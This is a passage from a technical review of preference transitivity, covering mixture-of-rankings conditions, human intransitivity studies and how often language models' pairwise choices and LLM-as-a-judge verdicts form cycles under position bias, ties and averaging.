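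Choices that look more sensible can violate the same condition. For example, an adviser might pick place A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices rank the places A, B, C, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. Given the first two rates, an adviser choosing from a mixture of rankings would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

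| Choices | A over B | B over C | C over A | Weak | Strong | Sum | Mixture possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy ranking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | Yes |
| Ranking with a smaller lead over C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | Yes | No | 1.75 | Yes |
| Bob's adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes | No | 2.1 | No |
| Jim's adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | No | No | 2 | Yes |
| Strong cycle | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No | No | 2.7 | No |

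Choices can therefore satisfy weak stochastic transitivity without satisfying the mixture condition, and vice versa. A tester who reports only one of them leaves open whether a single ranking, several rankings or neither could explain the choices.

#### More than five options

The conditions on triples guarantee that some mixture of rankings fits the choices when there are at most five options. With six or more, choices can meet every condition even though no mixture fits.

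For example, take six options in three pairs: A and a, B and b, C and c. Each lower-case option always beats the two capitals from the other pairs, and all remaining choices are even. No triple has a sum above 2. But no ranking can put both A above a and B above b, because a always beats B and b always beats A, so the four options would form a cycle. The same holds for the other pairs, so a ranking can put at most one capital above its own lower-case partner. The probabilities that A beats a, B beats b and C beats c can therefore add up to at most 1, but here each is 0.5, so they add up to 1.5.

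With more than five options, the tester has to look for suitable weights on the rankings directly. Wasson and colleagues did this for their seven moral principles. They listed all 5,040 rankings and used linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear conditions, to check whether any weighted average of the rankings matched the 21 choice probabilities. This quickly becomes difficult, because ten options have 3,628,800 rankings, and 50 have too many to list. The conditions on triples can still rule out a mixture of rankings for 50 options, but passing them doesn't establish that one exists.

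#### Errors and averages

A sum above 2 doesn't prove that the preferences are cyclic. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) describe someone with the fixed ranking A, B, C who errs 5% of the time on A against B and on B against C, but 25% of the time on A against C. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A then sum to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15. No mixture of error-free rankings could produce that sum, but a single transitive ranking with errors does.

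Errors of this kind can't explain the strong cycle in the last row of the table. If the error rate is below one half and doesn't depend on which option the ranking favours, errors move every choice probability towards one half. If all three links are above one half after the errors, they were at least as high before them. A sum above 2 must therefore have been above 2 before the errors, which a mixture of rankings can't produce. The remaining explanations are cyclic preferences and errors that favour a particular option, such as a preference for longer text or for a certain label. A tester who finds a strong cycle should check for such errors first.

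Averaging can also create a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give the example of two sets of choices, each of which fits a ranking. In the first, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. In the second, they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. The same could happen when averaging a model's answers to two wordings of a question.

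By contrast, if choices satisfy the mixture condition under every wording and order, their average does too. But the average can also satisfy it when the separate choices don't, so pooling wordings and orders before testing makes a mixture easier to find. It is safer to run both tests on each wording and order separately, and then on the average.

### Two meanings of "random utility model"

Papers on language models use "random utility model" for two families of models. Chawla and colleagues use it for one score per option plus independent noise. This model implies strong stochastic transitivity, and they test it by measuring how far choices fall short of that condition. Wasson and colleagues let the utilities vary together in any way that produces no ties. Each draw of utilities then gives a ranking, so their model is a mixture of rankings and implies the condition on sums.

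Jim's adviser satisfies the second model but not the first. Saying that no random utility model can explain a set of choices is therefore a much stronger claim in the second sense. Chawla and colleagues reject random utility models but do not rule out mixtures of rankings, and they then propose a mixture as the explanation. As Wasson and colleagues use the term, a mixture of error-free rankings is itself a random utility model.

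Economists use the term even more broadly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues include models in which each pair has its own noise, so the person who errs 25% of the time on one pair also counts. Such a model can violate both the strong condition and the condition on sums. To know what a rejection rules out, a reader needs the model's assumption about noise, because the name alone doesn't specify it.

### Claims of intransitive preferences in people

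Psychologists have argued about these problems for decades. Much of the debate concerns a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky, in which people repeatedly chose between gambles that ranged in small steps from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Tversky reported that some people's majority choices formed cycles, and many later authors cited this as proof that human preferences can be intransitive.

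Regenwetter and colleagues reviewed the data from this experiment and more than 20 other studies. They found several recurring problems, most of which could also affect a test of a language model:

- Many studies counted cycles without a model of random variation, or treated a majority cycle as proof of cyclic preferences.
- Some looked only for the cycle they expected, or tested each pair separately, which raises the chance of a false positive.
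- Forced choices between similar gambles kept the probabilities near one half, where cycles easily arise by chance.
- Standard significance tests give wrong results when the hypothesis consists of inequalities. An earlier reanalysis with a corrected test found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in Tversky's data.

They then tested whether mixtures of rankings could explain the choices. Tversky's eight participants had each made 20 choices for each of the ten pairs of gambles. Six of them broke the condition on sums, but only one by more than chance could explain. Tversky had selected these eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices, which makes the one significant violation less impressive.

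The researchers also ran a new experiment with 18 people, whom they did not select in this way, and three sets of five gambles. Each person again made 20 choices for every pair, separated by other questions to make the answers closer to independent. Of the 54 resulting datasets, two significantly violated the mixture condition, fewer than the 2.7 expected from a 5% false-positive rate. However, both came from the same person. If they were independent false positives, the chance of this would be only 2 in 53, so that person may have been a real exception.

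In the new data, too, the number of cycles was a poor guide to whether a dataset violated the mixture condition. The researchers grouped each person's first answers to the ten pairs into one round, the second answers into another, and so on, which gave 20 rounds with ten triples each. The two datasets that violated the condition contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples out of 200. Twelve of the datasets that did not significantly violate it contained more than 29, and one had 55, which is more than coin flips would produce on average. Many cycles from choice probabilities near one half can be weaker evidence of a violation than a few cycles from probabilities far from one half.

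Low statistical power seems unlikely to be the main reason the test rarely rejects. When the researchers simulated choices from 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives that no mixture of rankings could produce, their test rejected the mixture in 77% of cases. They also reanalyzed 107 datasets pooled over participants and found only four significant violations, but this result is less informative about individuals. Pooled choices are a mixture of rankings if every person has a ranking, but pooling can also hide people who don't have one. The review also found exceptions, including significant violations in four of 12 gray jays from a study of food hoarding.

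#### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to separate preferences from noise using the time people take to choose. They relied on the well-established finding that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Suppose someone picks A slowly in 20 of 30 choices and B very quickly in the other ten. The slow choices suggest a small advantage for A, and the fast ones a large advantage for B, so A's majority doesn't settle which option the person prefers on average.

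They infer a preference for A only if, at every point in time, the person has chosen A at least as often as B. In the example, B is ahead 10 to 0 after the fast choices, so they can't infer a preference. The researchers prove that when this condition is met, the average preference favours A for any distribution of noise with a mean of zero. The result also holds for a mixture of rankings, because average utilities also form a ranking.

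They applied the method to two earlier experiments with gambles, one with 60 participants and one with 30. They considered every loop, meaning any sequence of options that returns to its start, whether or not the preferences along it form a cycle. On average, they could determine all the preferences along 21% of a participant's loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these loops, 19% in the first experiment and 14% in the second were genuine preference cycles.

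The method identified 19% of observed cycles (violations of weak stochastic transitivity) as genuine in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The rest could be noise or genuine, because the method couldn't determine all the preferences involved. These percentages are easy to confuse with the figures above, which measure something different. In the most common genuine cycles, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance for a much larger prize, which brought them back to the first gamble.

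This is stronger evidence for intransitive preferences than a count of cycles, but it depends on how well the researchers estimated the choice rates and response times. In the second experiment they had only 20 answers per pair, and when someone picked an option just once, they had only one response time for that choice. Random error in these estimates could produce some of the cycles, even if the theorem is correct.

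A tester can't apply the method directly to a language model that answers in one token, because the model does about the same computation whichever option it picks and however close the options are. For a model that reasons before it answers, the length of the reasoning might replace response time, but the tester would first have to show that the model reasons longer when its preference is weaker.

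## How often the choices of language models form cycles

One study of language models found cycles in fewer than 1% of cases, and another found them in 40%. We can't compare these rates directly because researchers count different things: triples of options that form a cycle, whole lists that contain at least one cycle, statistical tests that reject transitivity, or verdicts that change with the order of the options.

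The same errors can give very different cycle rates depending on whether the rate is the share of triples that are cycles or the share of lists that contain one. Suppose a model ranks seven options but picks the lower-ranked option in each pair with independent probability e. Any three options then form a cycle in one direction with probability (1−e)²e and in the other with probability e²(1−e), for a total of e(1−e). If e is 2%, about 2% of triples are cycles. But a list of seven options contains 35 triples, and about 26% of these lists contain at least one cycle.

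### Fewer cycles in larger models

The best-known claim that language models choose coherently comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They tested 18 open-weight and five proprietary models on 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times. They drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often the preferences among the three formed a cycle. This probability fell steeply as scores rose on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and was below 1% for the largest models. A model with a consistent ranking would form cycles about 1% of the time if it answered one pair in 100 wrongly.

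Larger models also chose more decisively, but this alone can't explain the result. A model that flipped a coin once for each pair and always repeated its answer would be perfectly decisive, yet 25% of its triples would be cycles. A rate below 1% requires choices that nearly follow a single ranking.

The choice of outcomes probably made this easier. Most random triples from such a varied list contain options that are far apart in value, such as $500,000, a job as a fry cook and the asteroid. A model can order these three correctly and still form cycles among a horse, a kayak and a cloud storage account, so the average over all triples is weak evidence of how it handles close comparisons.

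It's also unclear which answers the researchers counted. They didn't ask about every pair, and their procedure has an optional last step that fills in some missing answers from the fitted scores. Answers that come from one set of scores can't form a cycle, so including them would lower the rate of cycles. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the sampling of triples, but the appendix doesn't describe it.

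### Consistent answers without a preference

Song and colleagues found few violations of transitivity in a test that psychologists had designed for people. They gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 five lists of five gambles, three of them from Tversky's 1969 experiment. They used six formats, which combined two ways of showing the chance of winning (a fraction or a percentage) with three ways of showing the prize (with a dollar sign, with the word "dollars" or as a bare number). Each model saw every pair in both orders with ten random seeds, so it made 20 choices for each pair in each format. The ten models made 60,000 choices in total.

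Only one of 300 Bayes factors for weak stochastic transitivity gave substantial evidence against transitivity, while ten of 300 for a mixture of rankings gave substantial evidence against a mixture. Seven of these 11 violations came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eight occurred when the chance of winning was written as a percentage, and in six of those eight the prize also had a dollar sign. The format may therefore matter, although 11 cases are too few to say how much.

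These results don't establish that the models had preferences. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would choose each gamble in exactly 10 of its 20 comparisons with any other, because each pair appears in both orders. Its Bayes factor for a mixture of rankings would be close to the maximum of about 20, because mixtures cover only about 5% of all possible choice probabilities and probabilities of one half lie well inside that region. Its Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be about 1, which is inconclusive, because the majority choice switches from one option to the other at one half.

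The base models, which had learned to continue text but not to hold a conversation, show a similar pattern. They consistently fitted the mixture best but were poor at the task. One of them answered Gamble 1, then Gamble 2, then neither, so the researchers limited every model to a single token. All 11 violations came from the chat and instruct versions. Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made these models' answers more variable. Fine-tuning may instead have given them stronger preferences, since choice probabilities can violate the mixture condition only if some are far from one half. Separate results for the two orders would help decide between these explanations.

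### A few cycles spread over many lists

Wasson and colleagues reported much less consistency when models compared moral wrongs. They had five models, all with reasoning switched off, say which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation was described in one sentence and violated one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. The descriptions were divided into six groups of seven, ordered by severity. In the most severe group, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in the least severe, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler.

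Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each group in each order, and each set gave 21 choice probabilities. The researchers checked each set against three standards. A set fits a ranking if it satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, and it fits decisively if the model also favours the higher-ranked violation in every pair with probability at least 0.9. It fits a mixture if it passes the test for mixtures of rankings described earlier. The last column below shows the total number of cyclic triples the paper lists for each model.

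| Model | Fits a ranking | Fits decisively | Fits a mixture | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 420 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 420 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 9 of 420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 10 of 420 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 14 of 420 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

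Although 24 of the 60 sets (40%) contain a cycle, fewer than 2% of the triples are cyclic, which is much closer to the result of Mazeika and colleagues. If the choices were coin flips, nearly 100% of the sets would contain a cycle. The models' choices were thus mostly ordered, but a single cycle is enough to keep a set of seven options from being perfectly ordered.

The mixture test is also strict, but for a different reason: first-token probabilities have no sampling error, so the test can reject a mixture over a very small difference. In Llama 4's one decisive set, the model followed a single ranking with probability at least 0.9 on every pair, yet no mixture fits the set. To see how this can happen, suppose a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99, and A over C with probability 0.95. It then picks C over A with probability 0.05, and the probabilities around the cycle add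 up to 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.05 = 2.03, just above the limit of 2. The low count of 13 therefore doesn't mean that the other 47 sets were far from a mixture.

The counts also don't show how close the cyclic choices were to one half, so some of the cycles may reflect only near-indifference.

GPT-5.2's answers formed one cycle in each order, both involving the same three situations: a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general says he would never buy an American product. DeepSeek's answers also formed a cycle among these three in both orders. Wasson and colleagues count each model's violation as unchanged when the order is reversed, which makes position bias a less likely explanation here.

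### Rankings that turn upside down

Reversing the order changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of the 30 comparisons. In eight of the 30, the choices fitted a ranking in one order but not in the other.

In 14 comparisons, the model's choices fitted a ranking in both presentation orders. In five of these, two from Gemini, two from Grok and one from Llama 4, the second ranking is nearly the reverse of the first. For example, Gemini's two rankings of the fifth group of descriptions disagree on 20 of the 21 pairs. When a description wins a pair in one order and loses it in the other, the model has chosen the same position both times. Position therefore decided nearly all of Gemini's answers for this group, even though its answers in each order formed a perfect ranking.

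These five cases account for ten of the 36 sets that fit a ranking, so the 60% success rate partly reflects position bias. DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 had no such reversals, and GPT-5.2 gave the same ranking in both orders for two of the six groups.

### What averaging hides and creates

Testers often combine a model's answers before they look for a structure. To see how this affects the results, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. Four of the five models now fitted both a ranking and a mixture of rankings. The four rankings were almost the same, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, which is also where most people put them in an earlier study.

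The separate sets don't support reading this agreement as a shared moral hierarchy. Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 sets did. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their separate sets. The paper's text lists GPT-5.2 instead of Gemini among these three models, but its table shows that GPT-5.2 gave the averaged ranking in both orders for the fourth group. The researchers call the difference between the average and the separate sets an aggregation artifact.

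For Llama 4, averaging created cycles instead. Its separate sets of choices contained at most five cyclic triples each and 14 in total, but its averaged choices contained 11 cyclic triples out of 35 (31%), more than coin flips would produce on average.

However, the paper averages over both orders and all six groups at once, so we can't tell which step produced the shared ranking. Averaging over both orders is the usual correction for position bias, and the upside-down rankings show why it is necessary. Averaging over the six groups is harder to defend, because it treats a trap for cats and a blow with a ruler as the same option. Averaging the two orders within each group would separate the effects of the two steps, and the researchers have published the probabilities needed to do it.

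The ranking may also have a simpler explanation. In every group, people had rated the physical harm as worse than the disloyalty, so a model that judged only how bad each situation was, without weighing any principle, could produce the same first and last places. This doesn't affect the tests of transitivity, which check only whether the choices fit some order.

### Ties in judgements of text

Developers often use language models to judge which of two texts is better, and the cycle rate in these judgments depends heavily on how researchers treat near-ties. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare answers from 20 models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for ranking chatbots. They averaged the judge's label probabilities over both orders of the answers, with two calls for each order,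 and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

The table shows the two extremes among four triples of models that were studied closely. In one, each model performed clearly better than the next, while in the other all three performed about equally well. The rates are shares of instructions.

| Judge | Models compared | Violations with ties | Cycles without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Clearly different | 4.0% | 0.25% |
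| GPT-4-Turbo | Similar | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Clearly different | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Similar | 20.9% | 2.0% |

If ties are allowed, comparing three options in pairs has 27 possible outcomes. Fourteen of these violate transitivity, but only two are cycles of strict preferences. A judge that rates A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefers A to C, violates transitivity like the coffee drinker who can't taste one grain of sugar. Most of the violations in the third column are of this milder kind.

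This explains the large drop for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In over 96% of instructions, reversing the order changed at least one of its three verdicts. Averaging the two orders then gave many probabilities close to one half, which the tie rule turned into ties. Without the rule, even a slight difference counted as a preference, but these slight preferences rarely formed cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined them. A poor judge can therefore have a low cycle rate because its biases are consistent.

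They also used a measure that needs no rule for ties. For each pair in a set of three, they used a Bradley–Terry model to predict the judge's preference from the other two pairs, then measured how far the observed probability was from the prediction. For example, if a judge prefers A to C with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.6, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so A should beat B with odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. The average distance was around 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. This supports their claim that the weaker judge is less consistent, but preferences can be inconsistent by this measure without forming cycles.

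#### Rankings without cycles that still disagree

Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions. Cycles on individual instructions were rare enough for the other verdicts to outweigh them. The rankings still depended on how the researchers produced them.

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. The researchers tried each of the 20 models as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models kept their place between any two rankings.

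Under a single-ranking model such as Bradley–Terry, the choice of baseline wouldn't affect the ranking, because if A has a higher score than B, A also has the higher win rate against any third model. Rankings that change with the baseline therefore point to violations of strong stochastic transitivity, although random error can also swap models with nearly equal win rates. Such violations can occur without a cycle. For example, GPT-4-Turbo as a judge preferred its own answers to GPT-4o's half the time, and GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. We would expect it to prefer its own answers to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time as well, but the rate was 72%.

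Comparing every model with every other removes the need to choose a baseline. With a correction for length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.950 to 0.964. The small gain suggests that the baseline changed many models' ranks but didn't move most models far.

### Verdicts that change with the order

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sage, a larger test of judges that produces a figure easily mistaken for a cycle rate. Sage has 650 questions with six answers to each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, while in the hard version all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of 13 judges compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and could declare a tie.

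One paper reports that even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, meaning that their verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. However, its results table lists 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat, the version of GPT-5 tested. In the easy version of the test, the shares were 7.2% and 14.3%.

Their second measure, which does cover cycles, is the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30 per question, that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking that allows ties. In the hard version, the average was 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat.

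However, every pair with conflicting verdicts requires at least one change, even without a cycle. Gemini gives conflicting verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs, which accounts for an average of 3.75 changes per question, and GPT-5-Chat does so on 43.6%, which accounts for 6.54. That leaves 0.33 changes per question for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-5-Chat. Since each question needs a whole number of changes, at most about a third of Gemini's questions and a sixth of GPT-5-Chat's contain a contradiction that the conflicting verdicts don't account for. In the easy version, at most about 2% of either model's questions do.

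We can't tell from these limits how many cycles there were. When a judge gives conflicting verdicts on a pair, either verdict can fit the ranking, which may hide a cycle. Counting cycles would first require combining the verdicts from the two orders, as Xu and colleagues did.

Twenty graduate students also compared answers to 50 questions from each version, with a different student judging each order of the two answers. Their verdicts on a pair conflicted 14.5% of the time in the easy version and 33.2% in the hard one. These rates measure disagreement between people rather than the consistency of any one person, so they aren't a fair baseline for a model that judges both orders itself.

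#### Criteria that shift from pair to pair

Feng and colleagues suggest that judges use different criteria for different pairs of answers to the same question. This could produce cycles. For example, a judge might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter.

Researchers had the judge write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair. The share of conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed to reach a ranking fell by 11.0%. The researchers conclude that shifting criteria cause much of the inconsistency.

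The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence for this explanation of cycles. Verdicts conflict when a judge sees the same two answers in a different order, so criteria that depend only on which answers the judge sees can't explain the conflict. For every judge in the main table, conflicting verdicts account for almost 90% or more of the changes needed to reach a ranking. If that was also true in this test, the 16.1% fall in conflicting verdicts alone should have reduced the second measure by about 14% or more. That measure fell by only 11.0%, so the part that might reflect cycles must have grown. More consistent verdicts may have exposed cycles that the conflicting ones had hidden.

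### Tests that go beyond a ranking

Choices without cycles fit a ranking, but many uses of utility numbers need more than a ranking. For example, the two sets of scores given earlier for A ≻ B ≻ C rank the options identically, but a choice between B and an even chance of A or C can distinguish them. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, the gamble is worth 2, the same as B. With scores of 100, 7 and 0, the gamble is worth 50, far more than B's 7.

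Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare outcomes with gambles over those outcomes. They fitted a score to each gamble and compared it with the average score of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The difference was smaller in more capable models. They found the same trend when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the score for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average for the individual candidates.

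Another test checked whether the scores predict what a model says when it can answer freely. One question asked which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option in more than 60% of such questions. This is far better than chance when there are many options, but predictions based on the pairwise scores would still often be wrong.

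Choices over time can be inconsistent even if they never form a cycle on any one day. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or between 0.5 and 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the same extra delay reduces a payment's value less if the payment is already far away. Suppose the value of a payment is multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.1t), where t is the delay in months. Then $1,080 in a month is worth about $982 today, so $1,000 now is better. But if both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $470 and $455, so the larger one is better. An agent with these preferences would plan a year ahead to wait for the $1,080, but would take the $1,000 once it was available.

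This result may not generalise, because the main analysis left out models whose choices gave no consistent curve. Easier tests provide less evidence about utility. For example, all the models that Buchanan and Foster tested favoured a portfolio that was better in every respect, but this doesn't show that they can trade return against risk consistently.

### Comparing the rates

The table below lists the main rates and what each one measures. If every choice were a coin flip, 25% of triples would be cyclic, but this baseline applies only to the rows that count cyclic triples. Those rows also differ in how similar the options were and how the researchers combined the answers.

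| Study | Choices and models | What counts as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | States of the world, largest models | Cyclic triple | Under 1% |
| Wasson and colleagues | Moral wrongs, five models | Cyclic triple | 1.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Texts of similar quality, GPT-4-Turbo | Cyclic triple | 2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | The same | Any violation, including ties | 8.4% |
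| Wasson and colleagues | Moral wrongs, five models | Set of seven with a cycle | 40% |
| Wasson and colleagues | The same | Set of seven that no mixture fits | 78% |
| Song and colleagues | Gambles, ten Llama models | Evidence against weak stochastic transitivity | 0.3% |
| Song and colleagues | The same | Evidence against a mixture | 3.3% |
| Feng and colleagues | Similar texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verdict that changes with the order | 25% |

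Comparisons within a single study are better evidence of what raises the rate, and the clearest factor is how close the options are. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was more than ten times as high when it judged three similar models as when it judged three clearly different ones. Across all triples of the 20 models, Xu and colleagues also found that violations of transitivity were most common when the gaps in performance were smallest.

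Judging each pair in both orders instead of one random order also reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations of transitivity by 17% to 44%, depending on which models it compared. With one random order and a single call, even the averages over all instructions formed a cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. GPT-3.5-Turbo had slightly more violations with both orders than with one, because its verdicts depended on position and averaging them produced many ties.

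However, the effects of position bias and closeness in quality are hard to separate. For the three similar models, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same three verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped on 217 of the 805 instructions. One of these produced a cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588. Position bias could cause most cycles, but a judge is also more likely to change its verdict when two answers are almost equally good, and such answers would produce more cycles even without position bias.

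The evidence on whether reasoning makes models more consistent is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent when they raised its reasoning effort from low to high. But when Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo explain its reasoning before each verdict, the number of instructions for which order affected none of the three verdicts rose from 217 to 301, while the number of cycles roughly doubled, from 23 to 47. Switching reasoning off may therefore make more verdicts change with order without producing more cycles.

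## Why one model can hold conflicting rankings

Some cycles remain after a tester has balanced the order, wording and labels of the questions. A model may combine several criteria in each answer in a way that doesn't produce a ranking. It may also use a consistent ranking within each answer but sometimes switch rankings between answers. The two explanations predict different choice probabilities, so a tester can partly tell them apart.

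### Several criteria in one answer

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) shows how a sensible rule for weighing two attributes can create a cycle of preferences. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. When comparing two applicants, the employer picks the one with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the one with more experience.

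| Applicant | IQ score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 123 | 4 |
| C | 126 | 2 |

The employer picks A over B and B over C because the scores in each pair are within 3 points and the chosen candidate has more experience. But C's score is 6 points higher than A's, so the employer picks C over A. The employer ignores each 3-point difference but not the 6-point difference they add up to.

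This employer gives the same answers every time, so each of the three choices in the cycle has probability 1, and the probabilities sum to 3. For any mixture of rankings, that sum is at most 2.

To see whether people use such a rule, Tversky made small differences in the chance of winning hard to judge. Each card showed a gamble's payoff as a number but its chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. He expected people to compare neighbouring gambles by payoff and distant ones by the chance of winning. His first participant did this, picking the higher payoff 75% to 85% of the time in each neighbouring pair but only 15% of the time in the most distant pair. Another participant described the rule almost exactly in an interview. Asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

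The size of the steps also mattered. Of 36 other students, 13 showed the expected pattern with the original gambles. Only six did so when the steps in the chance of winning were twice as large, and eight when the steps in payoff were smaller.

Researchers still disagree about how common intransitive preferences are in people. According to *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020), early replications supported Tversky, but later research cast doubt on the evidence. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace part of the controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis, which did not allow for participants having different true preference orders. In four further studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the cycle predicted by the priority heuristic, a variant of Tversky's rule.

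A rule that is rare in people could still describe a language model. The judge in the earlier example, which decides close pairs by length and the others by quality, has the same structure. A tester can look for this rule by arranging options in equal steps along one attribute, comparing neighbours and extremes, and then widening the steps. If the model ignores small differences, the cycle should disappear once each step is too large to ignore. The test of Llama models on Tversky's gambles tested this rule only weakly, because it showed the chance of winning as a number.

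### Several rankings, drawn or combined

A cycle can also come from several consistent rankings. The adviser in Regenwetter and colleagues' example followed ABC, BCA or CAB depending on the day. In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May applied this pattern, known as Condorcet's paradox, to a single mind. He asked 62 students to compare three imaginary marriage partners. The partners ranked ABC by intelligence, BCA by looks and CAB by wealth. The choices of 17 students formed a cycle, and all 17 cycles ran in the direction produced by picking whichever partner is better on two of the three criteria.

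A student who counts criteria in this way always picks A over B, while the adviser does so two thirds of the time. Both use the same three rankings, but the student combines all of them in each answer, whereas the adviser draws one for each answer. A mixture of rankings can produce only the adviser's result.

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" whose decisions resemble voting. Their mathematical model draws one ranking at a time, although the metaphor suggests that the language model combines its rankings in each answer.

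### Testing for a single ranking

Their study used seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and the four tasks described earlier: jokes, Moral Machine characters, cities and isotopes. For each model and task, they first tested whether one score per option plus independent noise could explain the model's choices.

They began by ordering the options by Borda count, an option's average probability of winning against all the others. For options i, j and k in that order, the deficit is the amount by which P(i over k) falls short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires:

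max(0, max(P(i over j), P(j over k)) − P(i over k)).

In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75, the deficit is 0.05. The researchers averaged this over all triples.

Even a model with a consistent ranking has an average deficit above zero, because random errors can push a deficit above zero but never below it. To estimate how large a deficit to expect from noise, the researchers adapted work by Singh and Davidov and fitted a curve that gives each pair's choice probability from the gap between the two Borda counts. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls as the gap grows. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve, with the same number of answers per pair as in the real data, and counted how many had a deficit at least as large as the real one.

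The researchers rejected the hypothesis of a single ranking for nearly all combinations of model and task. To rule out effects of wording and order, they repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of four wordings and two orders. Every result was significant at the 5% level, and most had the lowest p-value possible with 1,000 simulations.

The size of the effect varied much more than its significance. The median excess over the simulated deficit ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. The 0.02-point excess is statistically significant but far too small to matter to a user.

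#### What the test can and can't rule out

Keeping the options in a fixed order doesn't remove position bias. Suppose a model's logits put A ahead of B by 4 and B ahead of C by 4, so that A is ahead of C by 8. The model also adds 6 to the logit of whichever option comes first. If C always comes before B, and both come before A, the model picks B over A, C over B and A over C, each with probability 0.88. These choices form a cycle even though the model has one ranking and a constant bias, because the bias is larger than the gaps of 4 but smaller than the gap of 8. Tversky's employer similarly chooses by experience when candidates are close in intelligence, and by intelligence when they are not.

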